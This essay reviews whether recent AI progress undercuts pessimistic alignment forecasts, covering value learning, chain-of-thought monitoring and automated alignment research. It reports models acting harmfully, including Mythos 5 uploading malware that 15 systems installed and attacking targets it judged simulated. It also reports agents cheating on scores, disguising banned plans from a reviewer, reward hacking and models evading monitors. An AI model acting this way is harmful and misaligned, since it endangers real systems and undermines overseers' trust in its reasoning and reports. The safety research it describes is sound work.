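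Anthropic has reported that its pre-release audits of Claude Mythos 5 produced misleadingly good results, which gave no warning of how badly the model could behave. In a security exercise that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

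It has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in it about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The improvement may be real, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. So evaluation awareness can also make a bad result hard to interpret, because a model that has identified its target as fake may attack it and still leave a real one alone.

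### Models that understand what people want

MIRI's researchers warned for years that people would find it hard to tell an AI system what they valued. In Yudkowsky's example, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie flings her out of it. Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron but leaves out everything else he cares about. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

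People could give GPT-4 vague instructions and it usually did what they meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should lead MIRI's leaders to think alignment is easier than they once thought.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. His claim was about a separate step called value identification, which means producing something people can consult to learn how good or bad any outcome is. A system that understands values doesn't necessarily provide this, because it might lie or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and he thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. If so, developers were close to having what MIRI had expected to be so hard to specify.

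In Barnett's summary of MIRI's reply, getting an AI system to pursue any chosen goal was about 99 percent of the problem, choosing the right goal was the other 1 percent, and the argument had never been about whether an AI would understand human values. He admitted this was a caricature, but Soares had written that "the lion's share" of the problem was pointing powerful cognition at anything at all. Soares also remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care.

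Barnett seems to be right about the history. In a 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for AI to learn values and making sure the system then pursued what it had learned, and he treated both as difficult. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. GPT-4 could understand English by 2023, but it was nowhere near able to control the Earth's destiny.

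AI learned to understand language years before it became dangerous. That timing matters more than the old argument, because it gave developers time to use this understanding for safety, and they have used it heavily. OpenAI's anti-scheming training gave a model rules in ordinary English and taught it to think about them. Anthropic uses one Claude model to invent situations that might tempt another to misbehave, and to grade what happens. Neither method would work with a system that followed instructions without understanding their intent.

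Several people objected that an average person's judgement will not be good enough once a far more capable system is searching for plans that the judge will approve. Suppose a language model judges plans well, except that about one plan in every million is disastrous and still gets its highest rating. A planner that considers a thousand plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one of these, but a planner that considers ten million will find about ten, and will choose one of them if they score higher than the good plans.

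Barnett thought this asked for more than MIRI originally had. In the story of the burning building, the wish left out ordinary human judgement. Yudkowsky later said that he wasn't asking for perfect values, only for an AI that wouldn't kill everyone. Barnett also pointed out that a system with common-sense morality would see that it shouldn't do anything drastic and irreversible. That is a good reply if the system acts on common-sense morality, but the objection still holds if the system only consults a judge that has common-sense morality and searches hard enough for the judge's mistakes.

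Another reader asked how a system's knowledge of values would come to govern what it does. The reader said this knowledge might be a few thousand unlabelled pieces of a network's trillion, with nothing linking them to the system's motives. Barnett answered that nobody needs to find the pieces because people can ask the model about values, but he accepted that asking doesn't motivate the model to act on those values.

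So the pessimistic model was wrong about how soon AI would understand people, and one argument for the difficulty of alignment became much weaker. This is a small positive violation. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument from evolution for expecting AI to have bad goals.

A year later Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He said that people around 2015 had imagined an AI system that pursued a slightly wrong goal to a terrible extreme, and that language models generally don't do this. A pessimist can answer that a system waiting for an opportunity to pursue a bad goal wouldn't do it yet either, in which case good behaviour doesn't show that a system is safe.

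The debate went badly, partly because many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of something he wasn't. One reviewer thought nearly everyone in the field had changed their mind between 2007 and 2023 about learning human values, and that some now found it hard to remember having believed anything else. If people waiting for a model violation don't write down what they expect, they may absorb the surprise without noticing that their model was wrong.

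### Reasoning that people can read

In 2021 Yudkowsky described an optimistic scenario in which people would see an AI system explicitly think that its operators were drawing unwelcome conclusions about it. He said this would require far more insight into a system's thoughts than anyone had into GPT-3, and he assumed that gaining it would take hard work. Wasil and Larsen, in their list of 19 miracles, hoped that networks would become easier to interpret as they improved. The networks stayed hard to interpret, but models began to write down much of their reasoning, which was a smaller improvement than the one hoped for.

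*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a sufficiently long piece of reasoning has to go through a model's written chain of thought. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers in one direction. After the last layer, the model produces a small piece of text. It can carry a result back to the earlier layers only by writing it down and reading it again.

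Reasoning models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so by default they use words roughly as people do, although they could still use them in a private code. Developers also tend to reward only the final answer, which puts less pressure on a model to make its written reasoning look respectable. The reasoning sometimes includes things that the model would never put in an answer. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag or block the action that follows.

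Monitoring a model's written reasoning is most reliable for tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, the model may write out its thoughts from a habit that can change. Korbak and colleagues thought the most serious risks would probably need long planning, but they left open whether all of them would.

They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary decisions could destroy it. If developers greatly increase training that rewards only results, models may drift away from legible English. If developers reward reasoning for being brief or inoffensive, models may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning they use. New model designs might let a model think at length without words. Even a careful developer who repeatedly finds bad reasoning and repairs the training that led to it may end up selecting models whose bad reasoning doesn't show.

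The authors worked at competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at universities and safety organisations. They asked developers to measure how well people could monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to the public, because companies embarrassed by it might then train models to make it presentable.

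These were requests, and the authors spoke for themselves, not their employers. Some work followed quickly. Three months later, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered an easy method, a prompt that anyone can give to a capable language model to grade how legible a piece of reasoning is and how much of the necessary thinking it includes. OpenAI made it a core research goal to keep reasoning open to monitoring, and it monitors its models' reasoning for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

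Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was one of the 2025 paper's authors. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. If unreadable reasoning turns out to be more efficient, a company that gives it up alone will fall behind. The paper's lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, were two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed that October.

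Being able to read a model's reasoning also doesn't tell us whether to believe it. When Anthropic first disclosed its security incidents in July 2026, it explained that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. Anthropic later decided that this reasoning didn't justify such strong claims. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real. The model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

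An automated monitor that relied on the reasoning would have caught two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the reasoning. Anthropic's researchers still found the bias by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. Readable reasoning is good evidence for investigators who have time to check it, but weaker evidence for a monitor that takes it at face value.

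This good news was more a surprise than a violation of Yudkowsky's model. He had thought such transparency unlikely, but his model didn't rule it out, and transparency doesn't give a system better goals. He had also predicted that a system would then learn to keep its visible thoughts unalarming and that its operators would be relieved.

It is also the clearest recent example of a window of opportunity. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, the warning came in July 2025, and a measurement that took few resources followed in October. Researchers were fairly well prepared to notice and study the opportunity, but they had no comparable way to preserve it, because that depended on what several competing companies chose to build.

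### AI systems that do alignment research

Yudkowsky had considered AI help with alignment a relatively plausible miracle, and by 2026 researchers could test part of the idea. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that, with very little human help, reduced problems such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other Anthropic researchers built agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic said these agents outperformed human researchers, and its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the work as a way for alignment to keep up with AI's growing abilities.

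A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August. It gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents worked on small, publicly downloadable models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

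Five agents worked on each failure at the same time for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the score for the other agents to see.

Chen and colleagues worked hard to avoid fooling themselves. The agents never saw the test questions. Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks combined, and it scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. An automated monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data, and each agent had to describe its method before it saw the result. For each failure, the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations to try to draw bad behaviour out of another.

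The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also did better in nearly all of the Petri audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

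The human ideas in that comparison came from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on an idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

But the people never learned how their ideas had scored, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that picking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. That is small compared with the 65-point difference on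 deception. The lack of feedback could explain much more of that difference, but finding out how much would require letting researchers try again after seeing their scores, as the agents did.

The agents were good at tuning methods that people had already invented. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published technique. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This may mean that agents no longer need human guidance, or that persistence matters more than insight on these benchmarks.

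The check for side effects was rather loose. A method failed it only if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of those falls could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of the agents responsible had retested the same model to get a better score by chance, though eight had tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 became a winning method. Detection relied partly on reading the agents' chains of thought, in which some openly explained what they were doing. If that reasoning stops being readable, people will have less reason to trust automated research.

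Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what the companies would need, in which a slightly weaker model works on a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, against 72 percent for the released model. That is impressive for the effort, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score itself, so the audit was a weaker check here than in the main study, where the agents had never done so.

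A pessimist doesn't have to be very surprised by this. Yudkowsky already expected that testing ordinary ideas in bulk would find a few that worked, and the agents have made this much cheaper. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. He doubted that such ideas would be enough, and the study doesn't test whether they are, because people already knew how to measure all ten failures.

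Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An agent needs a score to improve, and a new or rare failure has no benchmark to provide one. Mythos 5's recklessness was such a failure until Anthropic wrote a test for it. Agents could work on that problem now, but if a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to write a benchmark for it.

The study is therefore best seen as a surprise about speed. It would count as a violation if agents found a method that both sides had agreed beforehand to trust on much stronger systems. Anthropic was well placed to use the surprise because it had the agents and an unfinished version of its own model to try them on. Outsiders could repeat the main experiment, which needed only small public models and modest computing power, but not the one on Opus 4.8.

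### What the forecasters make of it

The people who made the original forecast have hardly changed their view. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote MIRI's statement that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding. A year later Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, who had previously worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving signalled strong disagreement.

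Others accept the good news and are still afraid. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an audience inside Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. These views are consistent because the pessimistic model mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet. For the same reason, good behaviour today can do little to reassure anyone who holds that model.

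Richard Hanania, a commentator who thinks people undervalue the case for optimism, compared the recent security incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, also argued that dangerous technologies usually show their dangers early. Anthropic's findings support the comparison up to a point. Its models were running without the usual protections, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. But an AI might try to defeat its safeguards, which a car can't do, and an AI that hid its dangerous behavior until it was strong enough would give no early warning.

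The more ambitious optimists dispute Yudkowsky's lesson from evolution. They argue that human writing is so full of judgements about right and wrong that a model learns values very easily, while the ability to act effectively is much harder to learn. They therefore expect good values to carry over to new situations more easily than dangerous abilities. In 2024 they could cite AI agents' poor performance on long tasks as evidence. By 2026 Claude models were working on security exercises for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, sometimes recklessly, which weakens that evidence.

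The good news should move a pessimist more if it counts as three pieces of evidence than if it counts as one. Suppose, as before, that she gives her model a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that each development was twice as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. Three independent pieces of evidence would raise the 10 percent to 47. But all three developments may have happened because companies trained their AI systems on human writing. That is how the systems learned what people value, why they reason in recognisable English, and how they can read and extend the research literature. If the three count as only one piece of evidence, the chance that her model is wrong rises to about 18 percent, and her overall estimate of survival rises from 2.1 percent to 3.7. She would then have to lower that estimate to account for the bad news of the same years, including agents that attacked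 real companies after audits had given no warning.
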